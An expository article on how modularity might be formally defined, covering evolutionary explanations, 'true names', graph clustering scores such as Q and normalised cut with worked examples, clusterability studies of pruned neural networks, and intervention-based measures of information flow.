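# Formal definitions of modularity: what makes part of a system a module

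## What would a precise definition of modularity have to achieve?

Modularity is the degree to which a system consists of relatively independent parts. Biologists use the word "module" for organs and for groups of interacting proteins, software engineers for pieces of a program, neuroscientists for regions of the brain, and machine-learning researchers for groups of units inside a trained neural network. In all these uses, a module is a part picked out by some criterion of relative independence, but researchers disagree about which criterion to use. Some count connections, some measure how much information passes between the parts, and some ask whether one can change or remove a part without disturbing the rest.

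Researchers have wanted a general definition of modularity for some time. In *On a Quantitative Measure for Modularity Based on Information Theory*, Polani, Dauscher and Uthmann observed that artificial-life research, which studies lifelike processes in simulation, had few measures that were both general and workable, and they proposed one. In *Clustering units in neural networks*, Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) still described defining and quantifying modularity as "an open problem".

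### Organs and tangles

Humans have a separate heart and liver rather than a single organ that does the work of both. The same separation appears at smaller scales. John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend), gathered examples in *Evolution of Modularity* (2019), drawing on a textbook by the systems biologist Uri Alon. Subunits of proteins keep their function when biologists fuse them to other proteins. Swapping a bacterium's receptor circuit makes it follow a different chemical. Manipulating particular genes in a fly makes it grow legs in place of antennae. There is also statistical evidence, which biologists can get by mapping a network of proteins, splitting it into groups with an algorithm, and comparing the connections within groups to those between them.

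A genetic algorithm imitates natural selection on a computer by scoring a population of candidate designs on a task and filling the next generation with mutated copies of the best ones. The designs work, but they tend to be tangles in which every part connects to every other. Why does simulated selection produce these tangles when natural selection produced organs?

The best-known explanation of why modularity evolves comes from Kashtan and Alon, who evolved logic circuits under different conditions. With a fixed goal, the circuits came out tangled. When the goal changed every 20 generations, always to another goal built from the same sub-tasks, the circuits became modular and reached a given level of performance faster. Researchers call this "modularly varying goals". It fits some facts about living things. Food, terrain and climate vary more or less separately, and animals have separate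 systems for eating and moving. By contrast, the job of the ribosome (the cell's protein-making machine) hardly varies, and most of its pieces have no obvious function of their own. But Wentworth had seen only qualitative evidence that natural evolution works this way, and according to *Modularity*, a topic page on LessWrong, the forum that hosted much of this discussion, no explanation is universally accepted.

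In 2022 a team at AI Safety Camp, a programme for people new to AI safety research, took up the puzzle. Modern deep-learning networks apparently have some modular structure, so modularity does not neatly separate living systems from artificial ones. The team hoped for what alignment researchers call a selection theorem, which would state the conditions under which a selection process, such as evolution or network training, produces modules. Their broader interest was in an agent's goals. If an artificial agent's goals were in a separate module, researchers might find that module, inspect it, and perhaps freeze it while the rest of the agent kept learning. The team offered this last idea to illustrate why the work mattered, and said they highly doubted it would succeed as it stood.

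A theorem about modules needs a definition of modules, and the team discovered early how easily a loose one fails. To state the hypothesis about varying goals, they had to define when a change of goal is modular. They proposed that a change from one task to another is modular if there are two networks, one good at each task, whose parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) differ only inside a single module. A commenter pointed out that large networks often have far more parameters than they need. If a tenth of the parameters suffices for either task, one can change only that tenth and leave the rest alone, so every change of task would count as modular. The commenter suggested discarding irrelevant parameters before applying the definition, but warned that one could probably game the word "irrelevant" as well. The team accepted the criticism.

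### True names

The team took its standard for a good definition from another of Wentworth's posts, *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022), which argues for agent foundations, the attempt to say in mathematical terms what goals, optimisation and agents are. The argument starts from Goodhart's law, the observation that a proxy stops tracking the thing it stands for once somebody optimises the proxy hard. Wentworth illustrates this with a story about a Soviet nail factory. Planners rewarded the factory for the number of nails it made and got masses of tiny useless ones, so they switched to total weight and got lumps of steel. The team's standard is what Wentworth calls a true name, a mathematical formulation that keeps matching the intended concept in new cases and under optimisation pressure.

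His example of a true name is mutual information. Suppose engineers fear that the secure equipment they are building will leak its internal signals by radio, so they design it to have zero correlation between the radio emission and those signals. A clever adversary still recovers some of the information using fourth-order statistics, which are averages of products of four signal values, whereas correlation uses products of only two. If the engineers had reduced the mutual information to zero, the adversary could not have learned anything about the internal signals from the radio emission alone.

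Correlation can miss a leak. Suppose the internal signal X is −2, −1, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the radio emission Y is X with its sign flipped whenever a fair coin lands tails. The random sign makes the average of XY zero, so the correlation is zero. But the average of X²Y² is 8.5, and it would be 6.25 if the two signals were independent. Y always has the same size as X, so anyone who picks up the emission can tell whether the internal signal was weak or strong.

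Mutual information registers a dependence of any form. For variables with discrete values the definition is

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂( p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) )

where the sum runs over all pairs of values, p(x,y) is the probability of the pair, and p(x) and p(y) are the probabilities of the values taken singly. When X and Y are independent, p(x,y) equals p(x)p(y), every logarithm is zero, and the total is zero. Now let two people watch the same fair coin. Both see heads with probability 1/2, where independence would give 1/4, so the ratio is 2 and its logarithm is 1. Tails gives the same, and the sum is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 bit. In the radio example the answer is also one bit, the bit that separates weak from strong.

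The less predictable a signal is, the more information it can carry. A unit in a neural network that fires on 5 of 10 inputs can pass on up to one bit about the input. A unit that fires on 9 of 10 is more predictable and can pass on at most −0.9 log₂(0.9) − 0.1 log₂(0.1) = 0.469 bits. The precision of the number a unit sends makes no difference if the receiving unit reacts only to whether that number is above zero.

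Wentworth also gives an "acid test" for recognising a true name. One must show, by proof and by experiment, that systems satisfying the definition have the other properties people expect of the concept. For example, a stretched spring gives a way to measure force, but physicists trust the concept because force is reliably related to mass and acceleration. Judging from the biological examples, one expects to be able to move a module to another system and have it still work, alter it without wrecking its neighbours, or understand it without first understanding everything else. A score that ranks hearts and livers above tangled circuits passes the test only if a high score also implies that the parts behave in some of these ways.

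A measure of modularity can also fail when a network is trained to optimise it. If training rewards small connection weights between two groups of units, the network can shrink those weights and amplify the weaker signals on the receiving side. The score then improves even though the two groups exchange the same information as before.

### Objections to the search

Perhaps some concepts have no true name. One commenter on Wentworth's post asked what the true name of a crab would be, or of a ghost. The commenter also noted that a clean theory may not be enough to solve a problem. The Standard Model of particle physics covers all the important physics of protein folding, but predicting how proteins fold took AlphaFold, an AI system. Another reader replied that concepts generally look messy until somebody finds the theory. Newton's early notes on optics are largely a collection of observations,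 and we can tell which ones mattered only in hindsight. This reader agreed about the crab, but suggested that a better candidate might be something like the way crab-like creatures use abstractions to reach their goals.

The history of optics is encouraging, but it is a case where the search succeeded, so it cannot show that "module" is more like "force" than "crab". Wentworth's account suggests a test. If a true name exists, it should apply wherever the concept does, so starting from cells, brains, or programs should lead to the same formula.

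Other critics objected to the radio example itself, because a finite sample cannot confirm that mutual information is zero. If two fair coins are each flipped three times and both land heads, heads, tails, the formula gives 0.918 bits for these observations, even though the coins are independent. A reply in the discussion distinguished approximation from generalisation. If a proxy is within ε of the true quantity everywhere, then maximising the proxy gives a true value at most 2ε below the maximum. Goodhart's law is a problem where the proxy is far from the true quantity. The critic answered that finite samples do not guarantee an estimate within ε either.

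That answer is correct for someone who can only watch a system from outside, but a designer is better placed. No general method decides whether an arbitrary program will ever halt, yet programmers routinely write programs that halt, because they know how they built them. Similarly, given certain assumptions about the equipment, proofs about information leaks rule out every way of exploiting the known signals, but they don't protect against a signal the designer forgot, such as the vibration of a component. The sampling problem is somewhat milder for neural networks than for radios, since researchers can read every internal value and repeat any run. The 2022 team intended to go further and treat the training data as the whole population, which would make the observed frequencies the probabilities and leave nothing to estimate. Their results would then hold for that data set but might not hold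 for other inputs.

Mutual information between pairs of variables can also miss what the variables reveal in combination. Suppose the secret key is one random bit, the equipment's electricity use is another, independent random bit, and the radio emission is 1 when the two differ and 0 when they agree. Any two of the three variables have zero mutual information, but an adversary who measures both the radio emission and the electricity use can work out the key.

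This refutes the original claim if one reads it as a promise of security against an adversary with other sources, but the formula is still correct. The engineers have to compute the mutual information between the key and all the adversary's possible observations taken together, which here is one bit. A version for whole systems, *multi-information*, measures how far the joint behaviour of many variables departs from what it would be if all were independent. *Prediction and Modularity in Dynamical Systems* (2011) applies it to modules. For the key, the meter and the radio, it is also one bit. Anyone who looks for modules by checking parts two at a time will miss dependences of this sort.

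One reader also objected to the idea of a true name itself, arguing that robustness under optimisation results from having the right concept but does not explain what makes it right, just as "it resists a push" describes inertia without defining it. Wentworth largely agreed. People have continued to debate how to judge this kind of work. Alex Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, calls the field "not really math, not really science", and one sceptic doubts that its idealised models are useful because nobody has yet connected them to real systems. Modularity is a comparatively fair test of that doubt, because small networks are easy to build and anyone with a proposed measure can compute it on one.

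### Systems, partitions, graphs and interventions

The candidate definitions share a few terms. A *system* is a set of elements and the relations among them, such as proteins that bind to each other, functions that call each other, or connected units in a neural network. A *partition* divides the elements into groups, the candidate modules, so that each element belongs to exactly one group. Four elements allow 15 partitions, including the one that puts all four in a single group and the one that puts each in its own group. Ten elements allow 115,975, so researchers studying large systems need a search method that doesn't try every partition.

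A *weighted graph* is a simplified picture of a system as points, called nodes, joined by lines, called edges. Each edge has a number for the strength of the connection. To turn a neural network into a weighted graph, a researcher has to decide what the numbers should be. The obvious choice is the size of the weight by which one unit multiplies the signal from another, but the researcher could equally use how often two units are active together.

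An *intervention*, written do(B=b), sets a variable B to a value b from outside, which cuts B's dependence on its usual causes. Interventions matter because two variables can share information without either passing it to the other. For example, if machines B and C each copy the result of a coin flip A, they share one bit. If we then force B to show heads, C still copies the coin, so B's value no longer gives any information about C's. If C had been copying B instead, C would show heads too. Intervening on B therefore distinguishes two arrangements that we could not tell apart by observing only B and C.

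### What the 2022 team required

In July 2022 the team published a list of conditions that a measure of modularity should satisfy. They reasoned that, as with a set of equations, enough conditions would leave few formulas that satisfy them all.

Their first condition is that modularity belongs to a system under a particular partition. For example, a system might have four nodes a, b, c and d, with one edge between a and b and another between c and d. No edge crosses between groups if a is grouped with b and c with d, but both edges do if a is grouped with c and b with d. The team scored a system by its best partition, on the grounds that this is the most natural way to take it apart. This requires some rule against putting everything into one group, which would leave no boundary to cross. They did not settle how many groups to allow.

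The measure should also have clear extremes, like a correlation coefficient, which is 0 for independent quantities and 1 for quantities that move in lockstep. The team assigned the lowest score to a system in which any two candidate modules share as much information as any other two, so that no partition keeps more of the computation within groups than between them. They assigned the highest score to a system whose modules do not communicate at all, such as two separate networks, each fully connected internally.

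"Perfect modularity" in this sense differs greatly from what an engineer would mean by the phrase. The components of a good stereo system are modular because one can replace the speakers and keep the amplifier. The components need cables to work as a system, but those cables lower its score on the team's scale. A heart that exchanged nothing with the rest of the body would get a perfect score, even though it would be useless. The top of the scale is therefore best treated as a fixed point for calibration. Nothing on the team's list distinguishes a well-chosen connection between modules from a careless one that carries the same amount of information.

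Modules should also be able to contain other modules. The team had biology in mind, where organ systems consist of organs, organs of cells, and cells of proteins that have parts of their own. A single partition cannot represent this nesting, so it must be possible to apply a measure again within each group it finds.

The condition that most shaped the project is that modularity should depend on the flow of information, not on the architecture. If a unit in a neural network never becomes active for any input, it transmits nothing, however large the weights on its outgoing connections. Similarly, two strong connections into another part of the network may have effects that always cancel. A measure based on connection strengths would wrongly indicate a large flow of information in both cases. Measures based on architecture also tend to depend on the type of network, and the team did not expect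 one designed for convolutional networks (common in image recognition) to work for transformers, the type behind current language models.

The team themselves raised a respectable argument against this condition. Evolution alters bodies and training alters weights, so a theorem about when these processes produce modules would seem to need a definition in terms of bodies and weights. They answered that modules seemed to be connected with abstraction, which means summarising a complicated thing by the few facts about it that matter elsewhere. Varying goals had appeared to favour modules, and modular networks seemed to generalise better. The abstractions that a brain or a network uses might even be modules inside it, a suggestion the team called pretty naive, though they thought there was something in it. Since abstraction concerns information, perhaps selection favours something informational,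 and the modules visible in the wiring are a by-product. This last step is the weakest part of the case for the condition, because the silent unit and the cancelling connections show that wiring can mislead, but not that wiring is irrelevant to selection.

The four conditions do not cover whether a part can be swapped, repaired or understood, which is what the acid test would check. A formula could therefore satisfy all four and still fail the test. It is also unclear whether any single formula can satisfy all four. The team went on to sketch a measure based on information exchanged under intervention, but they described it as only a building block. In their experiments, including an attempt to repeat Kashtan and Alon's result, they used a score from network theory that counts connections, because they had no better measure.

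## Is a module a densely connected cluster?

The 2022 team's stopgap score comes from network science, which represents systems such as friendships, food webs and the Web as graphs. In that field, a module (or "community") is a group of nodes with many edges among themselves and few to the rest of the graph. The definition is easy to apply because it needs only a list of connections, and biologists commonly use it to score the networks they evolve.

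### Counting connections

One might grade a partition by the share of edges that lie inside its groups, but then putting every node into a single group would earn full marks. Newman and Girvan (2004), in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*, dealt with this by subtracting the share one would expect by chance:

Q = Σ [ l_s / L − (d_s / 2L)² ]

The sum runs over the groups. L is the number of edges in the whole graph and l_s is the number inside group s, so the first term is the share of edges inside that group. A node's degree is the number of edges that end at it, and d_s is the sum of the degrees in group s. Since every edge has two ends, group s holds a fraction d_s/2L of all the ends. If we cut every edge in the middle and rejoined the loose ends at random, an edge would have both ends in group s with a probability of about (d_s/2L)². *A Review of Modularization Techniques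 in Artificial Neural Networks* (Amer and Maul, 2019) gives the same score as a sum over pairs of nodes. Each pair in the same group contributes 1 if an edge joins the two nodes and 0 otherwise, minus the probability that random rewiring would join them.

Two triangles joined by a single edge form a graph with 7 edges, 3 of them inside each triangle. The degrees in each triangle add up to 7. If each triangle is its own group, each contributes 3/7 − (7/14)² = 0.179, so Q is 0.357. Putting all six nodes in one group gives a Q of 0. The maximum Q is 1, and Newman and Girvan reported that networks with strong community structure typically score between 0.3 and 0.7.

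Q does not measure density, although the clusters it identifies are usually called "dense". If a graph consists of m disconnected pieces with equal numbers of edges, and each piece is treated as a module, its score is 1 − 1/m. This holds whether the pieces are densely connected or are trees, which have only just enough edges to stay connected. Two such pieces score only 0.5 and a hundred score 0.99, even though no edges run between the pieces in either case. Q therefore fails the 2022 team's condition that the top of the scale should mean "no communication between modules".

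The normalised cut, or n-cut, is the main alternative. Shi and Malik introduced it in 2000 for dividing images into regions. For groups X₁ to X_k it is

n-cut = Σ W(X_i, rest) / vol(X_i)

where W(X_i, rest) is the total weight of the edges that lead out of group X_i, and vol(X_i) is the total weight of all edge ends at the group's nodes. An edge inside the group therefore counts twice in vol(X_i). Each of the two triangles has one edge leading out and seven edge ends, so the n-cut is 1/7 + 1/7 = 0.29. Here a low score indicates well-separated groups.

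### How many groups?

Fortunato and Barthélemy (2007), in *Resolution limit in community detection*, found graphs on which Q is highest for a plainly wrong division into modules. One such graph is a ring of 30 cliques, with one edge between each clique and the next. Each clique is a group of 5 nodes in which every node has an edge to every other. Each clique has 10 internal edges, so the graph has 300 + 30 = 330 edges, and the degrees of the nodes in each clique add up to 22.

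If every clique is its own group, 300 of the 330 edges are internal, a share of 0.909. The share expected by chance is 30 × (22/660)² = 0.033, so Q = 0.909 − 0.033 = 0.876. Merging neighbouring cliques in pairs makes 15 of the linking edges internal. This raises the internal share to 315/330 = 0.955, while the expected share rises only to 15 × (44/660)² = 0.067. Q increases to 0.888, so maximising Q does not identify the individual cliques.

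With 20 cliques in the ring, keeping them apart would have scored higher (0.859 against 0.855), and with 22 the two scores are equal. Whether five particular nodes form a module thus depends on how many cliques there are elsewhere in the ring. Researchers call this the resolution limit. For two equal modules with one edge between them and one edge each to the rest of the graph, merging scores higher whenever each module has fewer than about √(L/2) internal edges. In the ring of 30 cliques this threshold is 12.8, and each clique has 10 internal edges. When modules share more edges with their surroundings, the problem can affect modules that contain up to a quarter of all the edges in the graph. This is hard to accept in a definition of a module, since whether a heart is an organ doesn't depend on how many other organs the animal has.

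Fortunato and Barthélemy advised looking inside each group again, and in the ring a second round does separate the pairs, but this approach needs a rule for when to stop. *Axioms for Distanceless Graph Partitioning* (2023) discusses a stricter requirement from earlier work, that any selection of groups from the best partition should also be the best partition of the smaller graph they make up. A rival score called the Constant Potts Model satisfies this requirement, but Q does not. The rule "every connected piece is one module" also satisfies it, even though that rule would return the entire ring as a single module. Adding more requirements is risky, because impossibility theorems show that some reasonable-looking sets of requirements rule out every clustering method.

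The normalised cut requires the user to choose the number of groups. Stephen Fowler, working under Wentworth's guidance in a 2022 training programme for alignment researchers, looked for a rule that would remove this choice. His example in *Identification of Natural Modularity* is a deck of 52 cards, with an edge between any two cards that share a suit or a face value. Each card has 15 edges, 12 to cards of the same suit and 3 to cards of the same value. People see two natural ways of sorting the deck, by suit and by value.

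When the cards are grouped by suit, 3 of each card's 15 edges lead out of its group, which gives 0.2 per suit and 0.8 for all four. (Fowler's figure of 0.2 for this partition is the value for a single suit.) When they are grouped by value, 12 of the 15 edges lead out, which gives 0.8 per value and 10.4 for all 13. The table also includes three other partitions and the Q score of each.

| Partition | Groups | n-cut | n-cut ÷ groups | Q |
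|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole deck | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two suits in each pile | 2 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| By suit | 4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| By face value | 13 | 10.4 | 0.8 | 0.12 |
| Single cards | 52 | 52 | 1 | −0.02 |

The n-cut in this table rises with the number of groups, so we can't use it to choose the right number. Fowler instead called k a "natural module number" if exactly one partition into k groups has the lowest n-cut. There are three equally good ways to sort four suits into two piles of two, so 2 is not natural. The number 4 is natural because there is only one best way to make four groups. The idea comes from communication, where telling somebody a natural module number is enough to tell them the partition. Fowler gave the natural module numbers of the deck as 1, 4, 13 and 52.

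However, 13 does not belong on the list. Suppose a group consists of n cards that all share a suit, or all share a value. Each card has n − 1 of its 15 edges inside the group, so a fraction (16 − n)/15 leads out. The fractions for any 13 such groups add up to (13 × 16 − 52)/15 = 10.4, whatever the sizes of the groups. Keeping three suits whole and cutting the fourth into ten pieces, for example, also scores 10.4. No partition into 13 groups scores lower, because a card in a group of n can't have more than n − 1 edges inside it. The partition by value therefore ties with a vast number of others. That leaves 1, 4 and 52. Any graph can be kept as one group or split into single nodes, so the rule recovers only one of the two sortings it was meant to explain.

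In the comments, one reader objected that many other short rules also pick out partitions, such as taking the lowest-scoring partitions whose groups come closest to equal size. Nothing in the post showed that uniqueness was the right rule. Fowler himself pointed out a problem with weighted graphs, the kind neural networks give. Tiny differences in the weights break ties between partitions, so a given number of groups can have a single best partition even when the graph has no clear modules. He thought fixing this would require a measure of distance between partitions, and he had at least five candidates. Another reader suggested assigning probabilities to partitions, since the border between two objects is often fuzzy, but did not know how to score the result.

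Daniel Filan, who had used the n-cut on neural networks, suggested dividing it by the number of groups. The result is the probability that an edge leads out of its group, if we pick a group at random and then pick one of the edge ends in it, with heavier edges proportionally more likely. This puts every partition on a scale from 0 to 1, but as the table shows, it leaves the ranking of the deck's partitions unchanged, and the whole deck in one pile still has the best possible score.

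Q does put the suits on top, and the reason is instructive. When all groups have the same total degree,

Q = 1 − (n-cut / k) − 1/k

so Q amounts to Filan's quantity with a charge of 1/k for using few groups. This charge rules out the single pile. It is also the source of the resolution limit, because it hardly changes once there are many groups. Going from 30 groups to 15 in the ring raises the charge by 0.033, which is less than the 0.045 saved by turning linking edges into internal ones.

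### Clusters that arise by chance

A network can have a high Q even if nothing has organised it. Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral (2004) showed this in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, using graphs in which every pair of nodes has the same probability of an edge. With 200 nodes and a probability of 0.02, a partition into 7 equal groups chosen at random has about 8 edges inside each group. But so many partitions are possible that at least one typically has about 36 edges inside each group. The graph has about 400 edges, so that partition's Q is roughly 7 × 36/400 − 1/7 = 0.49, well inside the range that Newman and Girvan had associated with strong communities.

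The subtraction in Q corrects for chance when the partition is chosen before seeing the edges, but users choose the partition with the highest Q after seeing them. Tiago Peixoto, a network scientist, compares this to searching a data set for patterns and reporting only the striking ones. In *Modularity maximization considered harmful* (2021), he maximised Q on random graphs of 1,000 nodes, each node with 5 edges. The example he shows produced 15 tidy-looking groups. He also maximised Q on 263 real networks and on versions of them with randomly rewired edges. The number of groups found in the rewired networks strongly correlated with the number found in the originals, although the rewired networks had no real groups.

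Guimerà and colleagues recommended comparing a network's score with the scores of random graphs. Peixoto's remedy is to abandon Q and infer the groups statistically, with a stochastic block model. This is a recipe for making random graphs. It assigns each node to a group and specifies, for every pair of groups, the probability of an edge between a node in one and a node in the other. Peixoto (2021), in *Inferring, explaining, and compressing*, describes how to reason backwards from a graph A to a partition b. By Bayes' rule,

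P(b | A) = P(A | b) P(b) / P(A)

where P(A | b) is the probability that the recipe would produce this graph from this partition, P(b) is the probability assigned to the partition beforehand, and P(A) is the same for all partitions.

The two triangles show how much this differs from Q. Suppose edges inside groups have one unknown probability and edges between groups another, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely beforehand. The chance of getting exactly this graph is 1 in 630 if the triangles are groups and 1 in 102,960 if there are no groups, which favours the triangles by 163 to 1. But six nodes can be partitioned in 203 ways, and at least one partition was likely to fit well by chance. If we give "no groups" a prior probability of one half and divide the other half equally among the other 202 partitions, the odds for the triangles drop to 163 to 202, slightly worse than even. For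 two cliques of five nodes with one edge between them, the same calculation gives odds of about 110,000 to 1 for the two groups.

This approach also avoided the resolution limit in Peixoto's tests. In a network built with 30 groups, he found 18 groups by maximising Q and all 30 with a block model. Zhang and Peixoto (2020), in *Statistical inference of assortative community structures*, developed the version he used, which is limited to groups with more edges inside than outside and can find as many of them as the data support. Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and Clauset (2018), in *Evaluating Overfit and Underfit in Models of Network Community Structure*, hid some of the edges in real networks and tested how well different methods could predict the hidden edges from the groups they found. A block model did well in general, but no method was best on every network.

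Peixoto (2021) suggests deciding whether statistical inference is needed by asking whether the conclusions would become less useful if the network turned out to be completely random. A conclusion that evolution or training favoured modules would, so a high Q alone is poor evidence for it. Randomness matters less when the question is whether a part can be detached, because a cluster with few outside connections is as easy to detach if it arose by chance as if selection produced it. Guimerà's random graphs are therefore a stronger objection to using Q as evidence of a cause than to using it to describe how separate the parts are.

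General block models group nodes that have the same pattern of connections to the rest of the network, whether or not they connect to each other. In a standard layered neural network, units in the same layer have no edges between them but connect to the same neighbouring layers. A general block model might well return the layers as groups, which correctly summarises the wiring but doesn't help someone looking for independent parts.

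### Clusters in trained neural networks

Filan and colleagues first applied the n-cut to trained networks in *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020). They used small image classifiers with four hidden layers of 256 units and pruned them, deleting the smallest weights during a final phase of training until only a tenth remained. They then turned each network into a graph with every unit as a node, including the input pixels and the outputs. Edges connected units in adjacent layers, and each edge's weight was the absolute value of the network's weight between those units.

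Finding the partition with the lowest n-cut is computationally infeasible for graphs of this size, so the researchers approximated it with spectral clustering. This method computes a matrix from the graph, uses the matrix's eigenvectors to give each node a position in space, and groups nearby nodes. They set the number of groups to four. For comparison, they shuffled the weights within each layer 320 times and clustered each shuffled network in the same way. Shuffling changes the arrangement of the weights but keeps their number and sizes the same.

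Pruned networks were often more clustered than all 320 of their shuffles, which places them above about 99.7% of comparable random networks. This was true of all ten networks trained on pictures of clothing, seven of ten trained on handwritten digits, and only one of ten trained on CIFAR-10, a harder set of photographs. Five of the CIFAR-10 networks were less clustered than every one of their shuffles. Dropout, which turns off random units during training, made the networks more clustered. This surprised the researchers, because dropout encourages units to draw on many others.

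Learning seemed to affect how clustered the networks became. Networks trained on too many randomly labelled random images to memorise ended up about as clustered as their shuffles. When the researchers cut the set to 3,000 images so that the networks could memorise it, each of the ten networks trained without dropout was more clustered than all of its shuffles.

The effect was real but small. For networks trained on handwritten digits without dropout, the average n-cut was 2.00, compared with 2.04 for the shuffles. Dividing by the number of groups, four, as Filan later suggested for the deck, gives 0.50 and 0.51. So about half the connection weight at a typical group led out of the group, compared with a fifth of the edges at a suit in the deck of cards. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* calls the networks "rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

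In 2021 the team replaced this paper with two others. One examined whether the clusters do specialised work. The other, *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021), kept the n-cut but called what it measures clusterability, a graph-theoretic analogue of modularity. This is a more modest claim than the first paper's title. The researchers now used 12 groups and usually 50 shuffles, and they extended the tests to convolutional networks. Pruning did not make small convolutional networks more clustered than their shuffles, and larger ones trained on CIFAR-10 typically weren't either, unless training combined pruning with dropout. Well-known networks trained on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, were reliably more clustered than 99 of 100 shuffles. The number of groups again affected the results. When the researchers divided pruned networks into only two groups,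 none was significantly more clustered than its shuffles.

One experiment tested the idea that clusters form when parts of a network compute different things. Each image showed two digits side by side. In the first task, the digits were the same and the network had to name the digit. In the second, the digits were independent and the network had to give the last digit of their sum, which should favour processing the two halves of the image separately. Networks trained on the second task differed more from their shuffled versions, but their n-cuts were no lower than those of networks trained on the first.

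Some networks also had an n-cut near zero because small groups of units had become effectively disconnected from the rest. The researchers thought these scores misrepresented most of the network, so they retrained the networks until the n-cut was clearly above zero. This was sensible, but it relied on a judgement about modularity that the formula does not contain.

They also trained networks to lower the n-cut directly, a pressure that a true name should withstand. Without pruning, the average n-cut fell from 10.02 to 8.93, but shuffling these networks' weights lowered it further, to 8.14. The improvement had therefore come from the sizes of the weights, and their arrangement was worse than a random one. The method worked better with pruning, where the networks averaged 5.51 against 6.31 for their shuffles, but accuracy on new images fell from 93.4% to 89.6%.

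### What the graph leaves out

The graph in these experiments contains only the absolute values of the weights, so the 2022 team's silent unit and cancelling connections both distort the n-cut. The graph omits biases, the constants that units add to their input before responding. Suppose a unit outputs zero whenever its total input is negative, as is common, and receives a single signal between 0 and 1. With a weight of 5 and a bias of −10, its total input is at most −5, so it never fires, yet its outgoing connections count in full. The graph also omits signs, so weights of 3 and −3 from two equally active units add 6 to the total between groups, even though their effects cancel.

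Shrinking a weight and amplifying the weaker signal afterwards can also make a tangled network look modular by the n-cut, without changing the function it computes. Take a chain of four units, a to b to c to d, with every weight equal to 1, and group a with b and c with d. The n-cut is 1/3 + 1/3 = 0.67. Now divide the weight into c and c's bias by ten, and multiply the weight out of c by ten. If c is a unit of the same common type, d receives what it received before. But the weights are now 1, 0.1 and 10, and the n-cut is 0.1/2.1 + 0.1/20.1 = 0.05. In some networks, one can also rotate a hidden layer, replacing its units with mixtures of them, without changing the output. Filan and colleagues normalised the weights when they trained networks for clusterability, but their basic measure for fully connected networks uses the raw weights.

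One advantage of looking only at weights is that the result does not depend on a choice of test data. A unit that stays silent on every training image may fire on a new one, and its connections will then matter. But the four-unit chain behaves identically on every possible input before and after the change, so no choice of data can explain the difference in its score. Researchers have to look at the signals that pass between groups of units to find out how much one group affects another.

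## Is a module a part that exchanges little information with the rest?

Rescaling the weights in the four-unit chain lowered its n-cut from 0.67 to 0.05 without changing what the chain computed. The mutual information between the units would have stayed the same, because multiplying a signal by ten doesn't change the probabilities in the formula. Mutual information is therefore an obvious replacement for connection weights, and a module would be a group of elements that has little mutual information with everything outside it. The 2022 team started with this idea but gave it up because two parts can share a lot of information without exchanging any.

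### Sharing without exchanging

Their example is a network that counts the ducks and the shadows in pictures. It might count them on two unconnected tracks. But ducks cast shadows, so the two counts are correlated. Suppose half the pictures show one duck with its shadow, and a quarter of the others show a shadow without a duck. Knowing whether there is a duck then gives 0.55 bits of information about whether there is a shadow. The two tracks therefore share at least this much information, although none passes between them.

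Units in the same layer of a neural network read the same inputs but are not connected to each other, so any mutual information between them comes from earlier layers. This dependence can still be worth measuring. *Modular-Relatedness for Continual Learning* (Shaker, Yu and Alesiani, 2021) uses it to help networks learn one task after another without forgetting the earlier ones. The method divides each layer into groups of units that depend little on one another, and restricts changes to a group more strongly where the old and new tasks are closely related. A measure of exchange could not have produced these groups, since it is zero for every pair of units in a layer. So the duck example is an objection to using mutual information as a measure of exchange, but not to every use of it.

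An obvious repair is to subtract whatever two parts B and C both share with their common input A. This three-way shared information is

I(A;B;C) = I(B;C) − I(B;C | A)

where the last term is the information that B and C would still share if we already knew A. But in a neural network B and C are both deterministic functions of the input. Once we know the input, nothing about B or C remains uncertain, so the last term is zero. The shared information then equals I(B;C), and the subtraction gives zero for every pair of parts in every network.

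Mutual information can miss what one part of a system gets from another. Suppose A is the number 345,789, B divides it by three, and C adds B's result, 115,263, to the original number. C uses B's result. C could in principle have done the division itself, but mutual information doesn't account for the work that B's result saves. The team compared this to telling someone the prime factors of a twelve-digit number. The number determines its factors, but the listener still learns something unless they had already worked them out.

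### Making the signal uncertain

To count B's message as news, the formula has to treat it as uncertain, even though the input determines it. The team proposed to make it uncertain by intervention. They would run the network on the training data and record how often B takes each value. Then they would run it again while forcing B to take values that did not match the input, drawn with the same frequencies as before, and record how C responded. Their measure of the information that C receives from B is

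Σ P(b) P(c | do(B=b)) log₂( P(c | do(B=b)) / P(c) )

where the sum runs over all values of B and C, and P(b) and P(c) are the frequencies from the ordinary run. This is the formula for mutual information with an intervention in place of an observation. The team had no proof that it was the right formula. They had reached it by intuition, and it gave sensible answers in a thought experiment with coins, but they had not tested it on anything more complicated. They were also unsure how to apply it when B and C each extend over several layers, so that information can pass in both directions.

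Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, had already developed a measure on the same principle. They compared the problem to tracing a river by adding a dye that does not naturally occur in it and looking for the dye downstream. One could similarly inject noise into a system and see where it turns up. But amounts of water add up and amounts of information do not, so this would not show how much information flows when nobody is injecting anything. Ay and Polani instead defined the flow from B to C as

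I(B→C) = Σ P(b) P(c | do(B=b)) log₂( P(c | do(B=b)) / P\*(c) )

where P\*(c) = Σ P(b′) P(c | do(B=b′)) is how often C takes the value c when B's values come from the interventions. The flow is thus the ordinary mutual information between B and C in an experiment where somebody sets B at random. It can never exceed the entropy of B, which is the number of bits B can carry.

The two formulas differ only in the denominator. The team divided by P(c), the frequency of c in the ordinary run, and Ay and Polani by P\*(c), its frequency in the experiment. If we split the logarithm, the team's measure becomes

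I(B→C) + Σ P\*(c) log₂( P\*(c) / P(c) )

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of P\* from P, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero if the two are identical and infinite if something that can happen under P\* has probability zero under P. So the team's measure is the flow plus the amount by which the experiment disturbs C's overall behaviour.

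In one of Ay and Polani's examples, two cells, X and Y, start in opposite states, and at every step each copies the other's state. An observer sees both cells alternate between 0 and 1, and would see the same if each cell ignored the other and reversed its own state. The information flow between the cells is one bit if they copy each other and zero if they don't.

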